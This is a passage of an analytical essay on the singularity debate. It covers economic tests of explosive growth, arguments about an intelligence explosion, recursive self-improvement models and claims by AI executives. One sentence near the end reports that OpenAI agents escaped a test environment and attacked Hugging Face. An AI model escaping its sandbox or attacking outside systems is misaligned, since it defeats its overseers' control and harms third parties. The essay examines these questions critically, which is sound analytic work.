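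The choice of starting year matters much more. At the rate since 1990, about 0.2 percentage points a year, the rise would take 200 years, so Nordhaus's margin of 20 years is far too narrow. The date also depends on the assumption that whatever has been raising capital's share since 2000 will continue for most of a century. Nordhaus admitted that economists do not understand the cause well, and called such projections "primitive".

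The date for information capital has a different weakness, which is that it depends on a threshold with no basis in the model. Nordhaus again used 80 per cent, but in his simulation that figure was capital's share of income, not the share of computers and software in the capital stock. At the growth rate of 1960 to 2012, information capital would take about 137 years to rise from 10.1 to 80 per cent of the capital stock. A lower threshold would bring the date closer.

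The ratio of capital to output may fall as a singularity approaches, rather than rise as Nordhaus's test assumes. In the late stages of his model, output per machine rises by 10 per cent a year, so each unit of output needs fewer machines. The ratio rises only if statisticians count a better machine as more capital, which they do imperfectly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab dropped the test because it expects the ratio to fall eventually, perhaps after an early rise.

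### Could the statistics be missing it?

Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued in 2015 that Silicon Valley was producing an explosion of productivity that nobody knew how to measure. A modern phone includes a decent camera, for example, but official price statistics made no explicit adjustment for such improvements. Overstating prices in this way would understate growth in real output.

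Nordhaus tested whether the statistics miss improvements in the technology that businesses buy, which is 77 per cent of the total. If airlines buy much better computers than the statistics record, they will carry more passengers with what appear to be the same inputs, so their measured productivity will jump. If this were happening everywhere, productivity would be accelerating in industries that use computers, but Nordhaus found no general pattern of that kind. Even in the computer and electronics industry itself, productivity growth fell from 11.0 per cent a year before 2000 to 4.5 per cent afterwards.

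His answer for consumers contains an arithmetic mistake. Their purchases of information technology came to about 2.5 per cent of GDP. Nordhaus wrote that if statisticians missed improvements of 10 per cent a year in these products, they would understate productivity growth by 0.025 per cent a year, which "hardly makes a dent". But 10 per cent of 2.5 per cent is 0.25 per cent, or a quarter of the productivity growth he measured for 2000 to 2014. An understatement of that size would matter a great deal in an argument about whether ordinary growth has slowed, but correcting it would still leave growth far below 20 per cent.

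### What changed after the 2015 draft

Nordhaus had circulated an earlier draft in September 2015 with two different tests. *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion, summarises them as whether capital goods were becoming very cheap and whether wage growth was accelerating. Both failed, because prices outside computing were falling fairly slowly and wage growth was slowing. The later versions replaced them with the tests of elasticity and hidden productivity.

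Robin Hanson, who had modelled economic history as a series of growth jumps, wrote about the 2015 draft in *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He reported that the data rejected four of the six predictions. Four of the six tests are also unsuccessful in the 2017 draft, but one of those is only ambiguous. The wage test would still have failed in 2017, since the appendix shows that American real wage growth slowed from 2.0 per cent a year in the 1990s to 1.1 per cent between 2000 and 2013.

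The revised view of elasticity matters more than the count. Hanson wrote that the best estimates in 2015 were below 1, which would make a singularity impossible in this model however good computers became. By 2017 Nordhaus put the figure at around 1, so a singularity was no longer impossible in the model. Hanson thought the paper set a good standard and asked whether anyone could find a simple economic model of a singularity that fitted the data better. It is fair to ask this of believers, though a model that fitted past data well could still be wrong about machines that do not exist yet.

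### Stanford's tracker

Nordhaus hoped his tests would become a running scoreboard, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab now keeps one. Nordhaus listed the lab's director, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, as a proponent of a "soft version" of the Singularity, so the lab's choice of tests is unlikely to be biased against the idea.

The lab kept Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, capital's share and information capital. It left out elasticity and hidden productivity because it could not get regular, reliable estimates of either. It then added other series, including interest rates and energy use, for a total of 12 indicators. These were the readings on 1 July 2026:

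| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all business equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output; growth of labour productivity; growth of total factor productivity; capital's share along the supply chain for electronics; the highest such share in any industry; energy consumption |
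| Contradictory | None |

Neither total factor productivity nor the supply-chain measures of capital's share are rising. Total factor productivity is the part of output that extra labour and capital do not explain. The supply-chain measures track the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to the owners of capital, including at the suppliers and their suppliers. A share of 100 per cent would mean that machines were making more machines without any paid human work.

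To rate an indicator, the researchers fit a straight-line trend with random variation to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019. They then simulate later values as if the trend had stopped in 2010 and only the random variation had continued. A current value in the top 5 per cent of the simulations counts as strong evidence, one in the next 15 per cent as mild evidence, and one in the bottom 20 per cent as contradictory evidence.

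If all the trends had stopped in 2010, about one indicator in five, or two or three of the 12, would score mild or strong by chance. The actual number is six. But under the lab's rule, old trends count even if they only continue at the same pace. Suppose a share has risen by 0.3 percentage points a year since 1997 and usually strays about one point from its trend. By 2026 it is 4.8 points above its 2010 level and scores as strong evidence, although it has not accelerated and the trend began long before modern chatbots. Both of the strong readings are continuations of this kind. The lab chose the rule so that lasting trends would count, and in Nordhaus's model a long rise in capital's share does come first. Several indicators also overlap, since a boom in software moves more than one of them.

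The growth readings are easier to interpret. Output and both measures of productivity were neutral, and a Singularity of Nordhaus's kind would have to appear in these statistics. The lab summarized that it saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

Ratings near a boundary can change even when little has happened. In an earlier version of the page, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated interest rates as neutral and noted that they were "elevated but not decisively outside of the historical distribution". The July version has the same note but rates them as mild evidence. The lab called the earlier version the Takeoff Tracker and used it to look for "explosive economic growth driven by AI". It uses the successor, the Transformation Tracker, to look for a change at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster, though the indicators and rules are the same. Neither version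 has a date or a threshold like Nordhaus's 20 per cent, so the tracker can be used to follow the direction of the evidence but not to show that a forecast has failed. The researchers warned in the earlier version that indicators consistent with a takeoff are "not necessarily proof" of one.

The energy results deserve less weight than the others. Nordhaus estimated that the energy needed for a calculation had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s. If efficiency keeps improving at a similar rate, computing could expand enormously without much effect on total energy use. Electricity generation could also rise for reasons other than computing, such as people buying electric cars.

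### One good year for productivity

Productivity figures for a single year are weak evidence either way. When demand recovers after a recession, a café can serve 20 per cent more customers with the same staff and coffee machine. Its measured productivity rises by 20 per cent, although nobody has invented anything. Economists therefore try to adjust for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment before they attribute a productivity gain to new technology.

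According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, the only recent years in which real GDP grew by more than 3.5 per cent were 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic recession. Neither year's growth had much to do with Kurzweil's law. Kurzweil himself acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book. If machines were already causing net job losses, the same output would take fewer hours of work, so productivity would by definition be rising markedly.

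Economists can detect a large change in productivity growth sooner than a small one. If annual growth normally varies by about 1.5 percentage points around its average, a lasting rise of one point would take about nine years to stand out clearly from the noise, while a rise of five points would stand out in the first year. AI could therefore already be adding usefully to productivity without economists being able to prove it, but they could hardly miss growth on the scale that Nordhaus meant.

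Investment might reveal more, because companies spend according to what they expect. Four big technology companies planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, which shows confidence. If all of it went on equipment that lasted five years, and the owners wanted a return of 10 per cent a year, the companies would need about $190 billion a year to justify it, less than 1 per cent of American GDP. They could rationally spend this much on a product they expected to be very profitable, without expecting anything like a Singularity.

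Interest rates come closest to measuring expectations of explosive growth. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in a decade has little reason to save now, so borrowers would have to offer a high rate to persuade them. If investors generally believed in an imminent Singularity, long-term real rates should be far above normal. They are only somewhat high, and heavy government borrowing could explain that. Investors can all be wrong, however. People who expect a Singularity to kill them or make money worthless also have reason not to save.

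### Whether a threshold would leave a trace

The most important objection to Nordhaus's tests is that they are designed to detect a slow build-up, while many believers expect nothing unusual until machines pass some threshold. On that view, statistics would look ordinary in the decades before a Singularity.

Nordhaus himself gave the example of an airline that reduces its pilots from two to one, which doubles output per pilot, and then from one to none, which makes it infinite. An economist who studied only the first step would have found a useful but limited improvement and could not have predicted the effect of the second from the data. Similarly, an elasticity measured while computers were helping people may not apply to machines that replace them altogether. AI could change the elasticity, which the simulation holds constant.

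This also weakens Nordhaus's assurance that the end of human labour's importance "will flash warning signals". In his model, if capital starts with 30 per cent of income and grows by 4 per cent a year, with no allowance for wear, economic growth takes about two decades to rise from 10 to 20 per cent. But this long warning follows from his assumption that technology improves at a steady rate and the elasticity stays fixed, so the model cannot show that a real Singularity would give as much warning.

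A participant in the forum discussion *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* similarly complained that Nordhaus relied on a small amount of fairly short-term data and an opinionated model of technological change. The participant still thought the tests counted against an early Singularity, because slow growth tends to persist, which suggested a delay of at least 20 to 40 years compared with Roodman's projection from long-run output. On economic arguments alone, this participant would probably put the chance of a Singularity by 2100 below 50 per cent, while keeping a meaningful probability that it would come soon. That seems a more reasonable reading of the evidence than Nordhaus's dates, which reflect only how slowly two statistics have been moving, though they look like estimates of when a Singularity will happen.

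The usual reply to the threshold objection is that a forecast that predicts no early signs cannot be tested until it is too late to matter. This is a good reason to distrust a confident date, but it does not make the forecast false. Someone who watched a pan of water only for steam would see none as it warmed from 20°C to 99°C, and would be wrong to conclude that it would never boil.

On the threshold view, past growth cannot support a Singularity either, as Sandberg recognised, so the view's defenders must give up the accelerating curves that many of them have used as evidence. They also have to explain why so many different jobs would cross the threshold together. If machines replaced pilots, plumbers, nurses and cooks in different decades, each replacement would affect wages and productivity separately. A single general-purpose AI might master many jobs at about the same time, but it would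 still need chips, power stations and, for much of the work, robots. Orders for these would appear in the statistics before the extra output did.

Instead of growth figures, a defender of the singularity forecast should offer some measure of the machines themselves, together with a reason to think that a particular level sets off the change. In the case of the pan of water, a cook who knows that water boils at 100 degrees can use a thermometer to give a fairly accurate warning. The usual candidate for the threshold in AI is the point at which AI systems can design better ones.

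## I. J. Good's intelligence explosion as an argument and as an equation

I. J. Good made the best-known argument that AI will improve rapidly once machines can design better machines. He defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

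Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he expected one by 2000. He was wrong about the date, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

Good compared the machine with any single person, but building an AI system takes a large organisation. A machine could be a better designer than each of a company's engineers but worse than all of them working together, and so might be unable to build anything better than itself. A defender can reasonably answer that the company would run thousands of copies of the machine, but the argument then depends on how many copies the company can afford.

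The other gap in the argument is that repeated improvement need not lead to an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, which designs one that is 5 per cent better, then 2.5 per cent, with the gain halving each time. Every machine improves on its designer, as Good said it would, but however many generations follow, none is more than about 21 per cent better than the first.

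### Chalmers's three premises

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill these gaps. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, Chalmers (2010) used "AI" for machines at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

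1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as nuclear war, an energy shortage, a ban, or a lack of interest.

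Chalmers gave two reasons to expect AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that intelligence might evolve on hardly any planets, and that only those planets would have anyone to observe it. Its evolution on Earth is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that intelligence is easy to produce. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

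Chalmers's step from AI to AI+ relied on what he called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain more exactly doesn't make the copy more intelligent either. Machine learning is a better candidate, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Companies now build AI this way, so the premise looks stronger than it did in 2010.

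The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's argument with the missing assumption added. The assumption, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This rules out the shrinking series of 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent gains. If AI++ means 100 times human intelligence, and each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the thesis needs to hold for only 49 generations.

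Chalmers offered little evidence for the thesis. He pointed out that the difference in design ability between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person seems relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

He had a better answer to people who doubt that "intelligence" names any single thing. The argument works for any ability that can be used to create systems with more of that ability, provided that people can build a system that has more of it than they do. Programming might be such an ability. If better programmers can write programs that are better still at programming, programming skill will explode, and any other skill that depends on it will rise too. But some abilities people care about, such as wisdom, might not depend on programming.

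A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks parodied the argument: a superteacher surpasses all existing teachers, and teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so there must be a "teaching explosion", which nobody expects. Chalmers replied that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better teachers, and that the human brain limits what anyone can learn. Both replies are sensible, but they show that Good's reasoning works only if the proportionality thesis holds for machines.

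As a forecast, Chalmers's conclusion is nearly untestable, because it allows centuries and makes exceptions for disaster and disinclination. The final premise is easier to test, since it would be false if machines more intelligent than any human tried for several decades to design much better ones, with plenty of resources and nobody stopping them, and failed. In 2010 Chalmers also said he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, and put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

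### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that a long period of accelerating growth would then leave machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He called the assumptions behind this growth "implausible" in the abstract of his working paper (Thorstad, 2022) and "undersupported" in the published abstract. The second word fits his arguments better, since they mostly show that believers haven't proved their case. Even so, he makes the much bolder claim in the published version that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial.

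He begins with the burden of proof, saying that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. That is fair to Bostrom, whose model in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* has intelligence reaching infinity after 18 months, but less fair to Chalmers, whose conclusion does not require accelerating growth. A machine that started at the human level and improved by a steady 17 per cent a year would be 100 times more intelligent after 30 years. Computers have improved faster than that for decades, although nobody has shown that intelligence can do the same.

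Thorstad's most important objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easily fooled fish in the shallows are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep Moore's Law going rose eighteen-fold. He argues that machines would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who looks for them.

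Thorstad is right that employing machines would not make the remaining ideas any easier to find. But an intelligence explosion would produce its own researchers, and progress could speed up if their number rose faster than the difficulty of the work. Thorstad's own figures make it possible to compare the two for computer chips. From 1971 to 2014, chip capacity doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled a little over four times. So each doubling of capacity took only about 14 per cent more research than the one before. If AI systems did the research and ran on the chips they were improving, each doubling would give them about 100 per cent more research capacity.

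His second objection is the bottleneck that also threatened Alexander's revived growth loop. If one-tenth of the work stays slow, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. New hardware also needs mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. A defender can reply that the slow share may shrink, and that if it falls to one-hundredth, the limit rises to a hundredfold. But the defender then has to explain how machines will take over the work that is now hard to automate. Construction, for example, might stay hard to automate for a long time.

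Physical limits also stop growth eventually. The smallest transistors are only about ten times the width of an atom, and packing more of them together makes a chip harder to cool. Chalmers accepts that physics sets a limit but sees little reason to think the human brain is close to it, since it would be surprising if evolution had just arrived at the best possible design. This seems right, and the existence of a limit does not establish how far intelligence could grow before reaching it.

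Chalmers argued in his 2012 reply that speed alone could take machines very far, even if better algorithms could not. He imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Five years contain about 158 million seconds, so this would take hundreds of geniuses working together, each running about 158 million times faster than a human. That speedup would require the kind of hardware growth that Thorstad doubts.

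### Do better computers produce better minds?

Finally, Thorstad objects that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

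The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they look, because the shape of the trend depends on the scale and there is no single correct scale. Ratings in these games use the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. Ord notes that the same progress looks exponential if researchers instead measure a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent. A gain of 400 Elo points multiplies those odds by ten, so if a program gained 400 points every decade, its odds would go from 10:1 to 100:1 and then to 1,000:1.

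Ord's point does not apply to the other fields, where the measures aren't built on logarithms. But the objection also matters less if the machines are already good enough to do research. A company with twice as much computing power could then run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability, which would double its research labour.

Thorstad has a good reply to the example of Turing. The example is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that proportionate gains would continue through dozens of generations. The example also doesn't distinguish intelligence from design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Chalmers could drop the word "intelligence" and refer only to design ability, but Thorstad doubts that Turing's machines had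 any design ability to compare. This part of the objection is out of date, because AI systems now help write the code for new ones, so it should be possible to measure whether better systems are proportionately better at this work.

### What the exponent means

Economists and computer scientists have turned the dispute into an equation. In its simplest form,

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is some measure of how capable AI systems are, dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, k is a constant and r is the exponent that decides the kind of growth. If A doubles, its percentage growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(r − 1). When r is 1, the growth rate stays the same, which gives exponential growth. When r is less than 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. When r is more than 1, the growth rate keeps rising and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

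The table shows what happens if A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 10 per cent a year.

| r | Kind of growth | A in year 5 | A in year 9 | A in year 19 | A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.9 | Never |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.8 | Never |
| 1 | Exponential | 1.6 | 2.5 | 6.7 | Never |
| 1.5 | Hyperbolic | 1.8 | 3.3 | 400 | Year 20 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 2.0 | 10 | None | Year 10 |

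To work out r, several recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

In Jones's equation, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and the constant δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for researchers getting in one another's way. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers produce about 1.5 times as much progress. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.4, every doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 24 per cent if the number of researchers stays the same.

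With a fixed number of human researchers, r is 1 − β. Since β is positive, r is below 1 and growth is slower than exponential. In Jones's account, technology has still grown exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, has grown exponentially too.

AI could change this by supplying the researchers. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) analysed the case in which AI systems do research as well as people, and, as Ord describes their model, used A for the efficiency with which those systems use computing power. If C is the total amount of computing power available, the amount of AI labour is L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

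dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

so r = 1 + λ − β. The additional λ appears because every gain in efficiency also adds researchers. Even if C never grows, A heads for infinity when λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, r is 1.2, and each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 15 per cent. With β at 0.8, r is 0.8 and growth gradually slows down.

This is Thorstad's first objection in a form that both sides can measure. He is right that β is positive, but his objection requires β to be larger than λ. In his figures for chips, an eighteen-fold increase in research produced a roughly three-million-fold improvement, which implies that β is only about 0.19 times λ. If λ is 1, r is therefore about 1.8, and r stays above 1 for any positive λ.

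The same comparison weakens Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom. In Bostrom's model, the speed of progress is the design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed to produce one more unit of intelligence. Thorstad says the history of chips shows recalcitrance rising. But the eighteen-fold rise is in the effort needed for each doubling, and a doubling in 2014 added millions of times more transistors than one in 1971. The effort for each additional transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. Thorstad is right that Bostrom ignored the growth in research effort, but correcting this only lowers r from 2 to about 1.8, which still implies an explosion, at least if transistor counts can stand in for intelligence. Thorstad's argument that they can't is stronger than his argument about recalcitrance.

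Chips are only one input to AI, and the values of λ and β for AI research are much less certain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes surveys and field experiments inside the leading laboratories to improve estimates of its key parameters. Ord adds that the model of Davidson and his co-authors describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour, not in intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. But the model would not be a lower bound if machines turned out to be poor substitutes for human researchers.

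### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows in his August 2026 paper that this is a peculiarity of the equation. If AI researchers share ideas, so that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, the equation becomes dA/dt = kA log A. A then grows as a double exponential, the curve Kurzweil favoured, which is faster than exponential but finite at every date.

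The two cases differ in how quickly the doubling times shrink. When r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the total time is finite. In Ord's example, the doublings take roughly 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of some unit of time. These times also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so A remains finite however long the process continues. The first ten doublings take about 2.9 units, the first thousand 7.5 and the first million 14.4.

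This matters because AI systems improve in rounds. Developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. If improvement were continuous, this would be a mathematical curiosity, because few equations fall between exponential and hyperbolic growth. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, biologists' term for the interval between parents and children.

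If improvement comes in rounds of a fixed length, A stays finite after any number of rounds, however much each one adds. For example, if dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time measured in years, continuous improvement takes A to infinity after one year. If A instead rises by A² at the end of each year, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 over the first five years.

Ord proves that a mathematical singularity in such a process requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period, and A to grow without limit. Beyond that, the amount each round adds hardly matters. If the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, there is no singularity even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If they shrink very slightly faster, with the nth round taking 1/n^1.01, A reaches infinity in a finite time even if that round adds only 1/n.

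Falling doubling times can therefore wrongly suggest that the doubling time will soon reach zero. If annual rounds multiply A by 2, then 4, then 16, then 256, the average doubling time during those rounds falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5. It continues towards zero, but every round still takes a year, so A never becomes infinite.

### Solomonoff's four years

In 1985 the American AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published a simple example in which the generation time does shrink fast enough. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems take over the research behind these gains. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The following ones take six months, three months and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, is four years, at which point the speed is infinite.

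Moravec later showed that the speed need not double each time for the total time to be finite. It is enough for the machines' speeds to rise as 1, 4, 9, 16, and so on, but not as 1, 2, 3, 4. Yudkowsky used a version of Solomonoff's argument in 1996 to predict a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later abandoned.

The natural objection that each doubling will be harder than the last makes little difference at the rate implied by the chip figures. If each doubling needs 14 per cent more work than the one before, and the researchers become twice as fast after each, the doublings take 2 years, then about 1.14, then 0.65, and the total rises from 4 years to about 4.7. The work would have to double each time to prevent the acceleration.

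A minimum generation time is a much greater obstacle. Suppose factories need at least three months, an arbitrary figure, to make new chips, so no round can be shorter than that. The first four doublings still take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, but the fifth and every later one also take 0.25. The table shows the computers' speed as a multiple of their starting speed.

| Time | No minimum | Three-month minimum |
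|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Year 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Year 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Year 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| Year 3.875 | 32 | 16 |
| Year 4 | Infinite | 32 |
| Year 5 | None | 512 |

With the minimum, growth becomes exponential after year 3.75, at four doublings a year. That is a sixteen-fold improvement every year, but not a mathematical singularity. The two columns agree until the minimum takes effect, so nobody could tell from the first three and a half years which one the computers were following.

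To an AI researcher running 32 times faster than at the start, a three-month wait for a factory would feel like eight years. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter asked in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) whether people inside an explosion would notice it if everything sped up equally. Chalmers answered that they could probably compare themselves with something that had stayed at its old speed. In practice, not everything would speed up equally, and a factory could serve as that comparison.

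Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. Some forms of recursive self-improvement, such as an AI system rewriting the software that organises its own work, take seconds. But these gains soon run out if the underlying model stays the same. Training a better model takes months, and replacing today's chip-making technology could take decades. AI may shorten all of these times considerably without bringing any of them close to zero.

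He therefore considers it plausible that an intelligence explosion would pass through several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes super-exponential. When the generation time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, and it levels off when AI systems approach some limit on their abilities. A hyperbola could fit the second phase well and still give a worthless date for reaching infinity, as von Foerster's hyperbola did for population.

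### What measurements can settle

Ord also shows that measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out a mathematical singularity without assuming the form of the equation. Suppose researchers find that dA/dt equals A² while A rises from 1 to 1,000. If the rule continues to hold, A will reach infinity. But the rule might change to dA/dt = 1,000A when A reaches 1,000, which gives exponential growth from then on. Both possibilities fit every measurement so far. A process could also grow slowly until A reaches 1,000 and explode afterwards.

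Even researchers who know the form of the equation may be unable to measure r accurately enough to tell whether A will become infinite. If A initially grows at 10 per cent a year, it becomes infinite after 1,000 years when r is 1.01, but never when r is 0.99. Yet after 20 years the two curves differ by only about 4 per cent, much less than the usual error in measuring something as vague as AI capability.

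A rising growth rate is not enough to show that a singularity is coming either. If capability grew at a continuously compounded rate of 10 per cent a month, then 20, then 30, and so on, it would increase more than a thousandfold in a year but still be finite at every later date.

The charge of unfalsifiability is therefore correct for the claim that AI progress will eventually reach a mathematical singularity. No finite set of measurements could refute that claim, or the claim that progress will never reach one. Believers who cite accelerating returns and sceptics who cite diminishing returns both need a reason to think the trend they cite will continue. A physical argument for a minimum time between AI generations is such a reason, and it counts against a mathematical singularity without any curve-fitting.

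The charge doesn't apply to forecasts about finite amounts. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes AI capability will literally become infinite. People in the field expect a very large increase in a short time. A forecast that computers will be 32 times faster four years after AI takes over the research can turn out false, and so can one that assumes the power law and states r. In the table of exponents above, r = 1.5 gives a 3.3-fold increase by year 9, so a 2.5-fold increase would count against a forecast that used that value. Most talk of an intelligence explosion isn't specific enough to test this way, because it doesn't include a measure of A, a value of r or a starting date.

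The choice of measure causes less trouble than it might seem, because changing to a logarithmic scale can't create or remove a mathematical singularity. A quantity that reaches infinity at a certain date does so on that scale too. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, raised the problem of scale behind Sterling's complaint about the word "intelligence", and Chalmers had already conceded that his argument fails on some scales.

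Some other changes of scale can make a measure reach infinity in a finite time. Suppose a system's error rate falls by one percentage point a year, from 4 per cent to zero. The average number of tasks it completes for each error rises from 25 to 33, 50 and 100, and then to infinity. The system has only stopped making mistakes on one set of tasks, and it may still be unable to do anything else. Ord warns that some popular measures of AI progress could reach infinity in much the same harmless way.

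He suggests that companies developing the most advanced AI should have to report their generation times. A fall from a year to six months and then three would be early evidence of the acceleration Solomonoff described, and a long period without a fall would count against it. Neither result would settle whether the generation time could approach zero.

Thorstad argues that if there is no explosion, people will have more time to notice dangerous AI systems and respond to them, but that may not be true. Ord cautions that AI research could become dangerously fast if machines just made it ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve. Thorstad's own bottleneck example also allows a tenfold speed-up. At that speed, a company six months behind its rival would be behind by what used to be five years of work, and governments would have about five weeks to respond to changes that would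 once have taken a year.

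## Measurements of AI systems doing AI research

Ord showed that nobody can predict how an intelligence explosion would end from how it begins, but it should at least be possible to tell whether one has begun. AI companies now publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI systems, and some of their leaders have concluded that recursive self-improvement is under way. The share of research done by AI has risen very fast, but measures of how quickly AI is improving do not yet show a matching acceleration.

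### Three claims that the loop has begun

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He called the use of AI in AI research a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code with no human help. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took "event horizon" to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman can't have meant the point at which prediction fails, because he went on to predict systems with novel insights in 2026 and robots that do real-world tasks in 2027.

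A year later Altman went further, saying in a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). OpenAI's agents had recently escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, replied that a Singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The agents were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson's test is more specific than Altman's claim, but it measures independence rather than the ability to design better machines, which a perfectly obedient machine could also have.

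Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "since roughly this summer, AI has been advancing drastically faster", mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He said that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, he did not mean that the process was fully autonomous yet. The passage gives no figure for "drastically", so it is hard to say what would show that he was wrong.

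The most careful of the three statements is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), by 22 researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. It defines an explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. The researchers think that automating AI research could cause one, but they do not claim that it will or that one has started, and they write that productivity gains have not yet reached the necessary threshold. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, first reports that the researchers say self-improving models "will create" an explosion, but adds later in the article that they consider it far from certain.

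Chan and colleagues admit in a note that they have not worked out exactly how to recognise an explosion, though the kind they describe could be observed within a year or two. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper from the same month, Tom Cunningham, an economist at the testing organisation METR, and eight co-authors reserve the term for capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time. No finite set of measurements could confirm this, so the paper concentrates on a weaker event, "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up even when nobody adds more staff or computer chips.

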